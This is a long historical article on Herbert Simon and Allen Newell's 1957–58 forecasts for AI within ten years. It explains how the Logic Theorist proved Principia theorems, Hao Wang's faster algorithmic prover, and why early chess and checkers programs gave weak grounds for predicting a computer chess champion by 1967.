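# Simon and Newell's 1957–58 predictions: a computer chess champion and machine-discovered theorems within ten years

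## What Simon and Newell predicted in November 1957

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, told a banquet of operations researchers that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He also predicted that, in the same period, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He had prepared the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it early in 1958, when artificial intelligence (AI) was only a few years old as a field. When the ten years ended, no computer was near the chess title. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by then writers on AI had long been quoting the forecasts as a warning against optimism.

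### The authors and the banquet

Simon came to computers from economics and political science. He had spent years studying the limits of human decision makers, who rarely have the information or the ability to calculate the best choice. The biographical profile *Herbert A. Simon* places that work before his first contacts with computers. By 1955, according to INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, he had concluded that understanding decisions required a theory of how people solve problems, and that only computer science offered a way to study such a theory.

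Newell was eleven years younger than Simon. He had studied physics at Stanford, then left graduate mathematics at Princeton after a year to join the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, where he worked on logistics for the US Air Force. Simon describes their meeting in his memoir *Allen Newell* (1997). RAND had built a full-scale simulation of an air-defence warning station to watch how the crews worked, and Simon arrived in 1952 as a consultant. The laboratory needed fake radar maps, so Newell and Cliff Shaw, a RAND systems programmer, got a primitive card-programmed calculator to work out the positions of the aircraft and print them. All three men had thought of such machines as doing arithmetic, and it was a small revelation to see one arrange symbols that stood for aeroplanes.

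In September 1954 Newell heard Oliver Selfridge of Lincoln Laboratories describe a running program that learned to recognise letters, and he immediately decided to study thinking by simulating it. He moved to Pittsburgh the next year, while RAND kept paying his salary and Shaw collaborated from California. By the summer of 1956 they had a working program, the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in elementary logic. Simon and Newell preferred to call this kind of work "complex information processing" rather than "artificial intelligence".

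The banquet was part of the Twelfth National Meeting of the Operations Research Society of America. Operations research is the use of mathematics to make practical decisions. For example, an analyst might list how much machine time each factory product needs and how much profit it brings, then compute the most profitable mix. The society's journal printed the address in its January–February 1958 issue as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), subtitled "the next advance in operations research". According to a note, Simon presented the paper but its content was joint work. The note cited as precedent the verse in Genesis where Jacob impersonates his brother: "The voice is Jacob's voice, but the hands are the hands of Esau." The forecasts are therefore as much Newell's as Simon's, although later writers often credit them to Simon alone.

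In part of the address, which the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints in *How Adam Smith's Idea of the Division of Labor Led to the Digital Computer* (2019), Simon traced the computer back to Adam Smith. The French engineer Gaspard de Prony had agreed to produce logarithmic and trigonometric tables so large that he could not hope to finish them in his lifetime, even with three or four experienced helpers. In front of a bookshop, he opened Smith at the chapter on the division of labour in pin-making and resolved to manufacture logarithms like pins. He set up two workshops that did the same calculations separately as a check on each other. These workshops gave the English mathematician Charles Babbage the idea that machinery could do the clerical part, so Simon told his audience that the real inventor of the digital computer was an economist. He offered this as comfort to people like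 himself from the "soft" fields, and as an example of knowledge developing in unexpected ways. The story also suited the rest of his talk, in which he proposed to turn the way managers think into something a machine could do.

### Ill-structured problems, algorithms and heuristics

Simon began by arguing that operations research had succeeded only with well-structured problems, which people can state explicitly and in quantities, and then solve by known and feasible computation. He called all other problems ill-structured and gave several reasons a problem might fall into this group. The variables may not be numbers, as when an executive drafting a sick-leave policy has to find the words for it. The goal may be vague, as when someone judges the quality of an educational system or the effectiveness of a public relations department. Or there may be no practical algorithm, which Simon thought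 was true of most practical problems.

Simon said that most of the decisions executives face every day, and certainly most of the very important ones, lie closer to the ill-structured end. Operations research had therefore done more for the factory manager and the production-scheduling clerk than for the vice-president and the board, who still relied on judgement and hunch. This was a fairly blunt message for a dinner audience of operations researchers, but Simon also offered a remedy.

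The remedy depended on a contrast between algorithms and heuristics. An algorithm, in this sense, is a systematic procedure that is sure to solve every problem of a given kind. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually shortens the search for a solution but doesn't guarantee finding one. Simon and Newell both got the idea from the mathematician George Pólya, who had taught Newell at Stanford and whose *How to Solve It* (1945) treated heuristic as the art of discovery. A few months before the banquet, they had extracted a heuristic of their own from the record of one person solving logic problems. The person compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, recalled an operation that had reduced such differences before, applied it, and started again. This method often reaches the goal, but not always.

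Simon used mathematical proof to show the difference. He said one could devise a simple algorithm to check a finished proof. Finding the proof was the "creative" and "intuitive" part of the work, and the Logic Theorist used heuristics for it.

In chess, it is easy to calculate how much computation a guaranteed solution would take. A player in a typical position has about 30 legal moves, and the opponent has about 30 replies to each. The possible continuations form a game tree, with the present position at its root. One move by one player is a ply. The branching factor is the average number of continuations that a player or program examines from each position. A search d plies deep with branching factor b reaches b^d positions at the last ply. With a branching factor of 30, two plies give 900 positions, four give 810,000 and six give 729 million. A whole game of some 80 plies gives roughly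 10^118. An algorithm could play perfect chess by following every branch to the end and working backwards, but no machine could ever finish running it.

If a rule of thumb picks out the five most promising moves in each position and the program ignores the rest, searching four plies means examining 625 positions, more than 99.9 per cent fewer than before. But the winning move may be among the 25 that the program ignored. Chess has exact rules and a clear goal, but it still counts as ill-structured in Simon's sense because the only known algorithm is useless in practice. Much of the optimism of 1957 rested on the hope that good rules of thumb could eliminate nearly all of the tree while keeping the good moves.

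### The evidence Simon offered

Simon told the banquet that he and his colleagues now had "the elements of a theory" of heuristic problem solving, which could be used both to understand people and to program computers. He also said, in extracts reprinted by Conversable Economist, that intuition, insight and learning were "no longer exclusive possessions of humans" and that any large, fast computer could be programmed to show them.

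Simon called the assertions very strong, apologised for having no time to give the detailed evidence, and warned that working examples of heuristic programs were "still very few", but he described several. Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen had written a program that learned to tell the letter O from A. The Logic Theorist found proofs, and its makers were also using it to predict how people would behave on the same problems. One computer designed small standard electric motors for a manufacturer, from the customer's specifications to the final design. Another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several had been programmed with the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music that a competent judge had told Simon was aesthetically interesting.

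These developments were modest, and Simon described them that way, but he was not cautious in his forecasts. He based them on the developments and the speed of research, and he gave no odds for any of the forecasts.

### The four forecasts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who became the best-known critic of such claims, quoted the forecasts in full in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Each one starts with the words "within ten years", and the first three concern what a digital computer will do:

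1. It will be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. It will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. It will "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most psychological theories will "take the form of computer programs" or else "of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

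The deadline was November 1967. Dreyfus proposed, with some malice, that researchers meet on the tenth anniversary to compare the predictions with what had been achieved.

The chess forecast is the easiest to check, because anyone can look up who holds the title. The clause about the rules complicates this slightly. Read literally, it would have voided the forecast if computers were banned, however badly they played. The more natural reading is that by 1967 some machine would be strong enough to win the title if the chess authorities let it compete.

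The second forecast requires a computer to discover a theorem as well as prove it. If a computer proves a statement that a mathematician had already conjectured, it is hard to say that the computer discovered the theorem. The theorem also has to be new and important, and Simon set no test of importance. For music, he named critics as the judges but did not say how many had to agree. One friendly review would hardly be enough, but the wording does not require a masterpiece.

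Unlike the other forecasts, the psychology forecast is about what psychologists will write and only indirectly about what machines can do. It makes sense only given Simon's view that a program which solves problems as a person does is a theory of that person's thinking. One can run the program and compare its steps with the person's. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wrote that such a theory should predict how a problem solver will perform on given tasks, explain which processes the solver uses and what mechanisms carry them out, and predict the incidental phenomena that accompany problem solving. Simon never moderated this view. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, quote a letter in which he refused to call the idea a metaphor and said that programs had the same claim to be theories as the differential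 equations of physics.

The second half of that forecast makes it much easier to satisfy, because a psychologist need not write any code. A theory stated in plain prose, such as that people take mental steps one at a time as a serial computer does, would arguably count as a qualitative statement about the characteristics of programs, applied to the mind. But the last few words still require the statements to be about programs. Conversable Economist leaves out this restriction by ending the sentence at "qualitative statements", and in that form almost any theory in psychology would satisfy the forecast.

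None of the four predictions requires a machine to pass for a person. A chess program, for example, could fulfill the first without being able to converse. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport, who was writing about the Turing test, emailed Simon to ask for a reference (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Simon replied that the predictions had nothing to do with that test, which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a human's.

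### The claim about a "visible future"

Simon followed the list with a much broader claim. He told the audience that he did not mean to surprise or shock them, if that was still possible in an age of nuclear fission, but that the simplest summary was that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that their powers would grow rapidly until, "in a visible future", the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

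This passage is the closest the address comes to forecasting what researchers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Simon attached no date to it, so he did not promise human-level AI by 1967. "Visible" suggests that he thought he could see it coming, and an audience that had just heard "within ten years" four times might well have assumed the same deadline applied. Without a deadline, no particular year could prove this forecast wrong, whereas anyone could say by December 1967 whether a computer was chess champion.

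The first half of the passage is a claim about the machines of 1957, and whether it was true then depends on what "think", "learn" and "create" mean. When a critic pressed Simon and Newell on this in 1958, they replied that they meant exactly what people mean when they use these words to describe human behaviour (quoted in Gigerenzer and Goldstein).

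## How the Logic Theorist found proofs

The Logic Theorist was the best evidence Simon had at the banquet, especially for the forecast about a new theorem. Newell, Shaw and Simon started with chess and settled on geometry in October 1955, but they soon switched to symbolic logic because a geometry program would have needed a way to handle diagrams. Moews and Shrager (2026) trace this history in *Executable Archaeology* and describe how the group tested the program before any computer could run it. Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students carried out its parts by hand. In January 1956 Simon told a class that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the students, remembered that they all looked blank. RAND's JOHNNIAC computer produced the first machine proof that August.

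### The task

The theorems came from chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica* (1910–13), the three-volume work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The chapter covers propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words such as "not", "or" and "implies". The letters p, q and r stand for any statements. "p implies q" is shorthand for "not-p or q", so it is false only when p is true and q is false.

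Whitehead and Russell began with five axioms, such as "(p or p) implies p" and "q implies (p or q)". A proof is a list of lines, and each line must be an axiom, an earlier theorem or something that follows from these by a rule. The Logic Theorist had four rules:

- Substitution: put any expression in place of a letter, everywhere the letter occurs.
- Replacement: exchange a connective for its definition, for example "p implies q" for "not-p or q".
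- Detachment: from A and "A implies B", write down B.
- Chaining: from "a implies b" and "b implies c", write down "a implies c".

Newell and colleagues put the problems at about the level of high-school geometry. They also compared them with chess, where a player may know every legal move and still not know which to make. Similarly, the rules of logic allow a great many steps, but knowing the rules isn't enough to choose among them.

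### The four methods

The program's simplest method was to use substitution and replacement to turn an axiom or known theorem into the one it was trying to prove. The first theorem in the chapter is "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", which means that a statement that implies its own falsehood is false. Substituting not-p for p in the axiom "(p or p) implies p" gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". By definition, "not-p or not-p" can be replaced with "p implies not-p", which gives the theorem.

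When substitution failed, the program had three other methods, each of which exchanged the goal for a different problem:

| Method | Goal | Known theorem it looks for | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment | B | A implies B | Prove A |
| Forward chaining | a implies c | a implies b | Prove b implies c |
| Backward chaining | a implies c | b implies c | Prove a implies b |

All three methods work backward from the goal, even the one called "forward chaining". For example, suppose the goal is "p or not-p". One of the axioms is "(p or q) implies (q or p)", and substitution turns it into "(not-p or p) implies (p or not-p)". By detachment, it is enough to prove "not-p or p", which is another way of writing "p implies p".

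The program put each new subproblem on a list. Each subproblem was an expression to prove, like the original goal, so the program could apply the same methods to it and possibly produce further subproblems. The search ended when substitution solved one of them, or when the program ran out of time, memory or things to try.

Newell and colleagues show how this worked for "p implies p". The program already had the axiom "(p or p) implies p" and the theorem "p implies (p or p)". Leaving out some of the blind alleys, the search went as follows:

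1. The program looked for a theorem it could turn into "p implies p" by substitution and found none that was similar enough.
2. It moved on to detachment. From the axiom "p implies (q or p)" it obtained "p implies (not-p or p)", which by definition is "p implies (p implies p)". The goal would then follow from p alone. But p can be any statement, true or false, so nobody can prove it, and this subproblem led nowhere.
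3. It later tried forward chaining. The theorem "p implies (p or p)" begins with the same p as the goal, so what remained was to prove "(p or p) implies p".
4. It tried substitution on this subproblem and found that it was an axiom.

The finished proof has three lines: "p implies (p or p)", "(p or p) implies p", and therefore "p implies p". These lines don't show that the program had also tried to prove p.

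### The British Museum algorithm

Newell, Shaw and Simon compared the Logic Theorist with a procedure that starts from the axioms and applies every rule in every possible way until it reaches the wanted theorem. They called it the British Museum algorithm, after the joke that monkeys typing for long enough would reproduce all the books in the museum. It would eventually find a proof if there was one. But the possible sequences of steps multiply as continuations do in chess, and the choice of steps at each point is unlimited because substitution can replace a letter with an expression of any length. Newell and his colleagues estimated that the algorithm would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

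The Logic Theorist avoided most of this work by starting from the goal. For example, to turn "p implies (q or p)" into "r implies (r or r)", it had to replace p with r because the result had to begin with r, so it never considered other replacements for p. The program also computed a rough description of each theorem: how many different letters it had, how many places for letters, and how deeply its parts were nested. It tried substitution only in theorems whose descriptions resembled the goal's, which were about a tenth of the list. It could also work on simpler-looking subproblems first.

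These are heuristics in Simon's sense, so they can miss a proof when the one theorem it needs does not resemble the goal.

### Thirty-eight theorems out of 52

In the main experiment, Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program the first 52 theorems of the chapter in the order they appear in the book. It proved 38 of them, or 73 per cent. About half of the proofs took less than a minute each, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. Most failures occurred because the program ran out of time or memory. Its methods could not prove one of the theorems, and the researchers suspected the same of another.

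This was a good result, but Newell and Simon had expected more. They had written in May 1956 that simulations by hand suggested the program would prove the chapter's theorems, according to Moews and Shrager.

Moews also ran the 1956 code, apparently for the first time on any computer, but he had to repair it before it would work. For instance, one routine could loop forever by replacing a letter with an expression that contained the same letter, and the published program could detect that it had found a proof but couldn't print it. After the repairs, it proved 40 of the 52 theorems. The code differs from the version that ran on JOHNNIAC, so this isn't an exact replication, but the result makes it hard to believe that the original figure was inflated.

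It is less clear which earlier theorems the program could use. According to Newell and colleagues, it stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. Moews and Shrager interpret the group's 1957 report to mean that the program could use every earlier theorem in the book, including those it had failed to prove.

### The shorter proof and Russell's replies

The program's most famous proof is of theorem 2.85, which comes after the first 52 in the chapter. The theorem is that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. Whitehead and Russell proved it in six steps, using three earlier theorems. The Logic Theorist found a shorter, more direct proof.

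The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt points out in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (2011) that anyone can see the theorem is true by considering two cases. If p is true, the conclusion holds. If p is false, the theorem reduces to the claim that if q implies r, then q implies r. But this reasoning doesn't use Whitehead and Russell's axioms and rules, and the machine's proof was interesting because it improved on theirs while using those same axioms and rules.

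Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote up the proof in a short note. A version dated 13 January 1958, two months after the banquet, lists "L. T." as its first author. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected it, and there are two accounts of why. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* says the journal was unwilling to publish a paper that a machine had helped to write. The other account is that the editor thought a new proof of an elementary theorem was not worth printing. Pratt looked for evidence of this in the book usually cited for it and found none. Still, a logic journal could have rejected a human author's paper for the same reason.

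Simon sent Bertrand Russell a report on the Logic Theorist in 1956, and Russell replied on 2 November. He was willing to believe that "everything in deductive logic can be done by a machine", according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 3086* (2004). He also wished that he and Whitehead had known of this "before we wasted 10 years doing it by hand", as quoted in Man Without Qualities' *Bertrand Russell* (2015).

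In September 1957 Simon wrote to Russell again about the "beautifully simple proof" and suggested that perhaps schoolboys shouldn't hear about it. Russell agreed, according to the exchange reprinted in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, and asked how anyone could expect boys to learn sums once they knew that machines did them better. He was also delighted to have an exact demonstration that "wisdom is not the same thing as erudition". Later accounts often report only the delight. The reviewer Albert Lewis, in *Problem-Solving*, finds a "sardonic touch" in both replies and thinks that Simon missed it. Either way, Russell's letter is weak evidence about what machines would do by 1967.

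The quality of the original proofs in *Principia* also matters. Whitehead and Russell compressed them more and more as the book went on. Daniel O'Leary, in *The propositional logic of Principia Mathematica and some of its forerunners*, describes using a computer to write them out in full. Most were easy to reconstruct, but others were difficult and some seemed impossible. Logicians had already improved on this part of the book in ways much more important than a shorter proof of theorem 2.85. Emil Post proved that its axioms are enough to derive every formula that is true whatever its letters stand for, and Paul Bernays showed that one of the five axioms follows from the others.

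### Hao Wang's program

In the summer of 1958, the logician Hao Wang programmed an IBM 704 to prove the same theorems by an algorithm. Wang (1960) reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* that the program proved all 52 in less than five minutes, or less than half a minute excluding the time spent reading cards and printing results. The Logic Theorist had taken 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45, which Wang's program proved in about three seconds. The Logic Theorist had also worked on theorem 2.31 for 23 minutes without finding a proof, and Wang's program proved it in about six seconds. The IBM 704 was faster than the Logic Theorist's computer, but not by nearly enough to explain these differences.

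Wang's program also worked backward, but without guessing. It wrote each problem as two lists of formulas with an arrow between them, meaning that if everything on the left is true, at least one thing on the right is true. It had ten rules, two for each of five connectives, for removing the first connective it came to. For Theorem 2.45, "not (P or Q) implies not P", the program starts with "not (P or Q)" on the left and "not P" on the right. To remove a "not", it moves the rest of the formula to the other side of the arrow. After two such moves, P is on the left and "P or Q" is on the right. It then splits "P or Q" into P and Q. Now P is on both sides, so the theorem must hold.

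Some connectives split a problem into two, and the program then has to solve both. But each step removes a connective, so the process always ends, either with a proof or with a demonstration that the formula is not a theorem. The program proved each theorem without using any of the earlier ones.

The method can still become slow. A proof of a formula with k connectives may need up to 2^(k+1) − 1 lines. One of Wang's examples, with 13 connectives, needed about 16,000 lines, and he estimated that printing the proof would take five hours. The theorems in *Principia* are much shorter than the worst cases, and his program proved more than 200 of them in under three minutes of computing.

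Wang expected people to call the comparison unfair, because the two approaches were so different, but he made it anyway. He wrote that there was no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, and that Newell, Shaw and Simon had not even managed to kill the chicken. He objected especially to their estimate of thousands of years, because it made heuristics look powerful by comparing them with a particularly bad algorithm.

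I think Wang was right about this.

 

The logician Martin Davis notes in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* (2001) that Post's 1921 proof already contained a simple algorithm for producing proofs in the style of *Principia*. The algorithm starts from a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the letters. Theorem 2.45 has two letters, so its table has four rows. Newell, Shaw and Simon knew about truth tables but set them aside because a table is not a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. According to Davis, they seem not to have known that Post had shown how to turn one into such a proof.

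The main reply to Wang is that he misjudged the program's purpose. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to know how people find proofs, and people don't search the way Wang's program did. Pratt adds that the three therefore had to keep to Whitehead and Russell's axioms, whereas Wang could choose a more convenient system. On this view, a critic would have to show that people don't reason by heuristics, or that they use different ones from the program's. Davis largely accepts the reply but thinks Newell, Shaw and Simon invited the criticism by writing as if the British Museum algorithm were the only alternative.

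But the reply defends the Logic Theorist as a model of human thought, and the theorem forecast was about what computers would achieve. A machine did not have to search as a person does to fulfill it. Wang's result removed the main evidence that heuristics gave computers an enormous advantage in finding proofs, at least in propositional logic.

Heuristics might still be useful elsewhere. Most of mathematics needs a richer logic, with words such as "all" and "some", and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide every question in it. Wang thought that partial strategies would deserve study there. Another of his programs, still unfinished, proved about 85 per cent of the more than 150 theorems of this kind in the next five chapters of *Principia* in about an hour. But all of those theorems fall within a simple part of the richer logic for which an algorithm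 exists. An important new theorem would probably have to come from outside that part, where Wang's procedure could run forever without an answer.

### From known theorems to a new one

Whitehead and Russell had already proved every theorem in the experiment and ordered them so that the earlier ones helped with the later ones. Newell and colleagues measured how much the earlier theorems helped the program prove theorem 2.12. With those theorems in memory, it found a one-step proof in about ten seconds. With only the axioms, it could not find a proof. When they added back only theorem 2.03 as a hint, it found a three-step proof in 15 minutes.

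They took this as a sign that the program resembled people, who also do better with hints and well-ordered exercises. But it is a bad sign for the forecast, because a mathematician looking for a new theorem has no textbook that supplies the intermediate results in the right order, and finding them is often most of the work.

The proof times were also discouraging, rising sharply with each additional step, "perhaps exponentially" in the authors' words. If each extra step made a search ten times longer, a computer a thousand times faster could find proofs only three steps longer in the same time.

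Even so, the program had found a proof that Whitehead and Russell missed and that its makers had not put into it, which was a real reason to think that machines might one day find new mathematics. Despite his criticism, Wang expected his kind of work to lead to "machine proofs of difficult new theorems" in the "not too remote future", though he set no date. In lectures reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers*, he called the results so far slight but better than he had expected.

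Wang also tried to have a machine choose the theorems, which the Logic Theorist never attempted. A separate program built formulas out of basic symbols, tested them and kept the nontrivial theorems. It tested about 14,000 formulas an hour and stored about 1,000 theorems. Its rules for triviality were crude. For example, it skipped formulas that differed only in the names of their letters, and some that followed at once from a theorem it already had. Wang had hoped these rules would leave a reasonably small number of theorems, but after a few hours the machine had printed so many that he did not try to analyse them.

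## The early game programs and the step from them to ten years

Simon had less evidence for the chess forecast than for the theorem forecast. No chess program had produced anything like the Logic Theorist's shorter proof of theorem 2.85, and he told the banquet audience only that several computers had been programmed with the "rudiments" of the game.

Newell had been much more careful two years earlier. In a 1955 paper he surveyed the difficulties that chess poses for a computer and suggested mechanisms for overcoming them. But he warned that these mechanisms were "so complicated that it is impossible to predict whether they will work", a remark Dreyfus later quoted against him. Two programs began playing chess between that paper and the banquet, and both were much simpler than the machine Newell had in mind.

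### The Los Alamos and Bernstein programs

A group at the Los Alamos laboratory that included the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote the first of these programs in 1956. Their computer, MANIAC I, performed about 11,000 operations a second, too slow for full chess, so they used a six-by-six board without bishops.

The program examined every legal move, every reply, and so on for four plies. It then applied an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without searching further, based on the pieces and the moves available to each side. It worked backwards through the tree from these scores, assuming that it would choose the move with the highest score for itself and that its opponent would choose the one with the lowest. This procedure, called minimax, selects the move with the best guaranteed score within the four plies searched. Each move took about 12 minutes.

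The program played one game against itself and lost another to a strong player who started without a queen. It then beat a beginner who had learned the rules about a week before. Newell, Shaw and Simon were pleased with this and wrote that "we have at least entered the arena of human play".

Alex Bernstein, a programmer at IBM and a good amateur chess player, completed a program for the full board with three colleagues in 1957. It ran on an IBM 704, which performed about 42,000 operations a second. Even this machine could not examine every move four plies deep in a reasonable time, so Bernstein used selective search, which examines only moves judged promising. In each position the program went through a fixed list of considerations, such as whether the king was in check, whether either side could win a piece and whether the program could castle. It kept the first seven moves this list produced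 and discarded the rest.

Four plies with seven moves in each position give 7^4, or 2,401, final positions. Bernstein's program took about eight minutes to choose a move, or about five final positions a second. At that rate, searching all 30 or so legal moves to the same depth would have taken nearly two days. The program played what Newell and his colleagues called two "passable amateur games". This was the best full-board chess any computer had played when Simon gave his talk.

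### The NSS program

Newell, Shaw and Simon described their chess program, usually called NSS after their initials, in 1958. It ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC, like the Logic Theorist, and they wrote it in a high-level language, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. Instructions in such a language are closer to the programmer's ideas than to the machine's basic operations, which made a complicated program easier to write and change but slower to run.

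Newell, Shaw and Simon built the program around familiar chess goals, such as keeping the material balance, controlling the centre and developing the pieces. Each goal had its own move generator, a routine that proposed moves likely to serve that goal. For example, the generator for the centre might propose advancing the king's pawn two squares. The program then checked the move against the other goals. If the opponent could capture the pawn, the loss of material would count heavily against it. To check for such captures, the program followed exchanges and other urgent replies until the position was quiet enough to evaluate.

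The NSS program could set a standard and play the first move that met it, without having to find the best one. Simon thought that people make decisions in much the same way, and he called this "satisficing". NSS was therefore a model of how people choose as well as a chess-playing program, and it came closer than the other two programs to the kind of problem solving he had described at the banquet.

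It was also the least finished. The 1958 paper reported that the program was "not yet fully debugged" and that little could be said about its behaviour, though it seemed good in the opening. In 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old novice. Since it was still unfinished in 1958, it cannot have given Simon much evidence about playing strength in November 1957. At most, its design gave him a reason to expect better programs.

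### Samuel's checkers program

The most impressive game program of the period played checkers. By 1955 Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that played what he called "a fairly interesting game", and in 1962 an improved version beat a former Connecticut champion. Even Dreyfus thought the early work on games was perhaps the most impressive in the field.

Samuel's program searched at least a few plies ahead and continued further when captures were pending, because a score taken in the middle of an exchange can be badly misleading. Its evaluation function was a weighted sum:

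score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measured a feature of the position, such as control of the centre or freedom to move, and each w was that feature's weight. Bernstein had to choose his program's weights himself, whereas Samuel found a way for his program to adjust its own.

The method relied on looking ahead, which usually gives a better estimate than looking only at the present position. The program scored a position directly, then searched ahead and scored it again. If the second score was higher, the direct score had been too low, so the program increased the weights of the features that tended to go with such errors, and if it was lower, the program did the opposite. Over many games, the direct score came to predict what a search would find. The program could play these games against a copy of itself. Samuel reported in 1959 that, after eight or ten hours of machine play, a program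 could learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

This was the best support for one of Simon's bolder claims at the banquet. In a passage that Conversable Economist reprints, he said researchers knew how to program computers to solve ill-structured problems "at least in a limited area", and to learn to solve them. If a program could improve by playing itself, nobody would need to write down everything a champion knows.

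But checkers is a much smaller game than chess. Captures are compulsory, and a player with no capture to make typically has about eight moves. Looking four plies ahead with eight moves each gives 4,096 positions, compared with 810,000 in chess with 30 moves each. Samuel had also supplied the features himself. The program could choose among them and change their weights, but it could not add new features.

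### How Simon got to ten years

Besides the working programs and the speed of research, Simon mentioned projects at other centres on translation, chess, engineering design, musical composition and pattern recognition. In the 1998 emails between Rapaport and Simon, he advised reading the entire article to understand the reasons for the predictions. However, a few working programs and a rapid pace do not by themselves give a figure of ten years. To get from them to a chess champion by 1967, one has to add some premises that Simon left unstated. The argument might go like this:

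1. In about two years, programs had progressed from almost nothing to proving theorems in logic, playing fair checkers and beating a beginner at a small version of chess.
2. Progress would continue at something like this pace.
3. The same kinds of heuristics would work at higher levels of play, with more and better rules but no fundamentally new idea.
4. Human masters examine few positions, so a program could also reach the top without an enormous search.

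Good evidence supported the claim about human masters. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose moves. The grandmasters did not search much more widely or deeply than the weaker players, but they considered better moves. They also examined far fewer positions than a computer did, perhaps several dozen before choosing a move. Simon and his colleagues could reasonably conclude that excellent chess was possible with very little search.

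Simon and Newell came close to stating the premise about heuristics soon after the talk. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, Newell, Shaw and Simon repeated the forecasts about a theorem and music and added that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence". Dreyfus dates the passage to 1958, but its likely source, Newell and Simon's *The Processes of Creative Thinking*, is dated 28 January 1959.

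The passage Dreyfus quotes does not mention the championship, although he presents it as part of the story of the chess forecast. Chess appears there, alongside logic, only as evidence for what computers would do in mathematics and music. So three years after Newell said that nobody could predict whether his chess mechanisms would work, he and his colleagues were using their experience with an unfinished chess program to support forecasts about other fields.

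### How much a computer could search

The forecast would have been safer if a computer could have won by brute force, examining nearly every continuation. The figure of 30 legal moves used so far is a little low. With the more usual average of 35, a four-ply search reaches about 1.5 million positions instead of 810,000.

A method called alpha-beta pruning can avoid much of this work without changing the result. Suppose a program finds that move A leads to an even position against the best reply. It then finds that the first reply it checks to move B wins one of the program's knights for nothing. It can skip the other 34 replies to B, because B is already worse than A and a better reply could only lower its value further. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Newell and Simon invented the method, and John McCarthy, Samuel and Alexander Brudno did so independently. Neither the Los Alamos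 program nor Bernstein's used it.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it starts with the worst ones, it may save nothing. If it always starts with the best one, then in a two-ply search it has to examine all 35 replies to the best move but only one reply to each of the other 34 moves, for a total of 69 positions instead of 1,225. For a branching factor b and a depth of d plies, the minimum number of positions is 2b^(d/2) − 1 when d is even and b^((d+1)/2) + b^((d−1)/2) − 1 when d is odd.

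| Plies | Final positions without pruning | Final positions with perfect pruning |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 3 | 42,875 | 1,259 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 5 | 52.5 million | 44,099 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 7 | 64 billion | 1.5 million |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |

Perfect pruning roughly doubles the depth a program can reach by examining the same number of positions. Real programs fall short of this because it requires examining the best moves first, and they can't reliably identify those moves before searching.

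At a tournament pace of about three minutes a move, Bernstein's program could examine 900 positions per move, at five a second. That is enough to search two plies with perfect pruning, but too few to search three, or even two without pruning. The program did a lot of work on each position. If a simpler one could have examined 100 positions a second on the same machine, it would have had 18,000 per move, enough for two plies without pruning or four with perfect pruning. Four plies is two moves by each side, and a master can often calculate a forced sequence several moves longer than that.

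Faster computers would have helped less than one might expect. A machine 100 times faster can search about 1.3 plies deeper without pruning, or 2.6 plies deeper with perfect pruning. Even a millionfold speedup, far more than anyone in 1957 had good reason to expect by 1967, adds fewer than four plies without pruning and fewer than eight with perfect pruning.

Simon was counting on heuristics rather than brute force, and the heuristics would have had to be extremely reliable. If a program examines only five moves in each position, 18,000 positions are enough for six plies, since 5^6 is 15,625. If the rules that pick those five moves included the best move 95 per cent of the time, the program would still discard the best move twice on average in a 40-move game, and it would have only about a 13 per cent chance of never doing so. Sometimes the second-best move would be nearly as good, but sometimes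 the program would lose a piece or miss a win, and a world champion would rarely need more than one such mistake to beat it. The program could also overlook its opponent's best replies.

### The weakest premise

The weakest premise was that heuristics would scale. To beat a beginner, a program must avoid giving away pieces and notice when its opponent does. Success at this is little evidence that it can beat a champion, which requires judging positions in which neither side has made an obvious mistake.

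The premise about human masters made this argument look stronger than it was. De Groot's players showed that someone who knows chess extremely well can manage with little search, but not how to put that knowledge into a program. Much of a master's skill lies in seeing at once which moves deserve attention, and masters often cannot explain how they do it. Programmers would have had to discover the rules behind this skill, if there were any, and nobody could say how long that would take.

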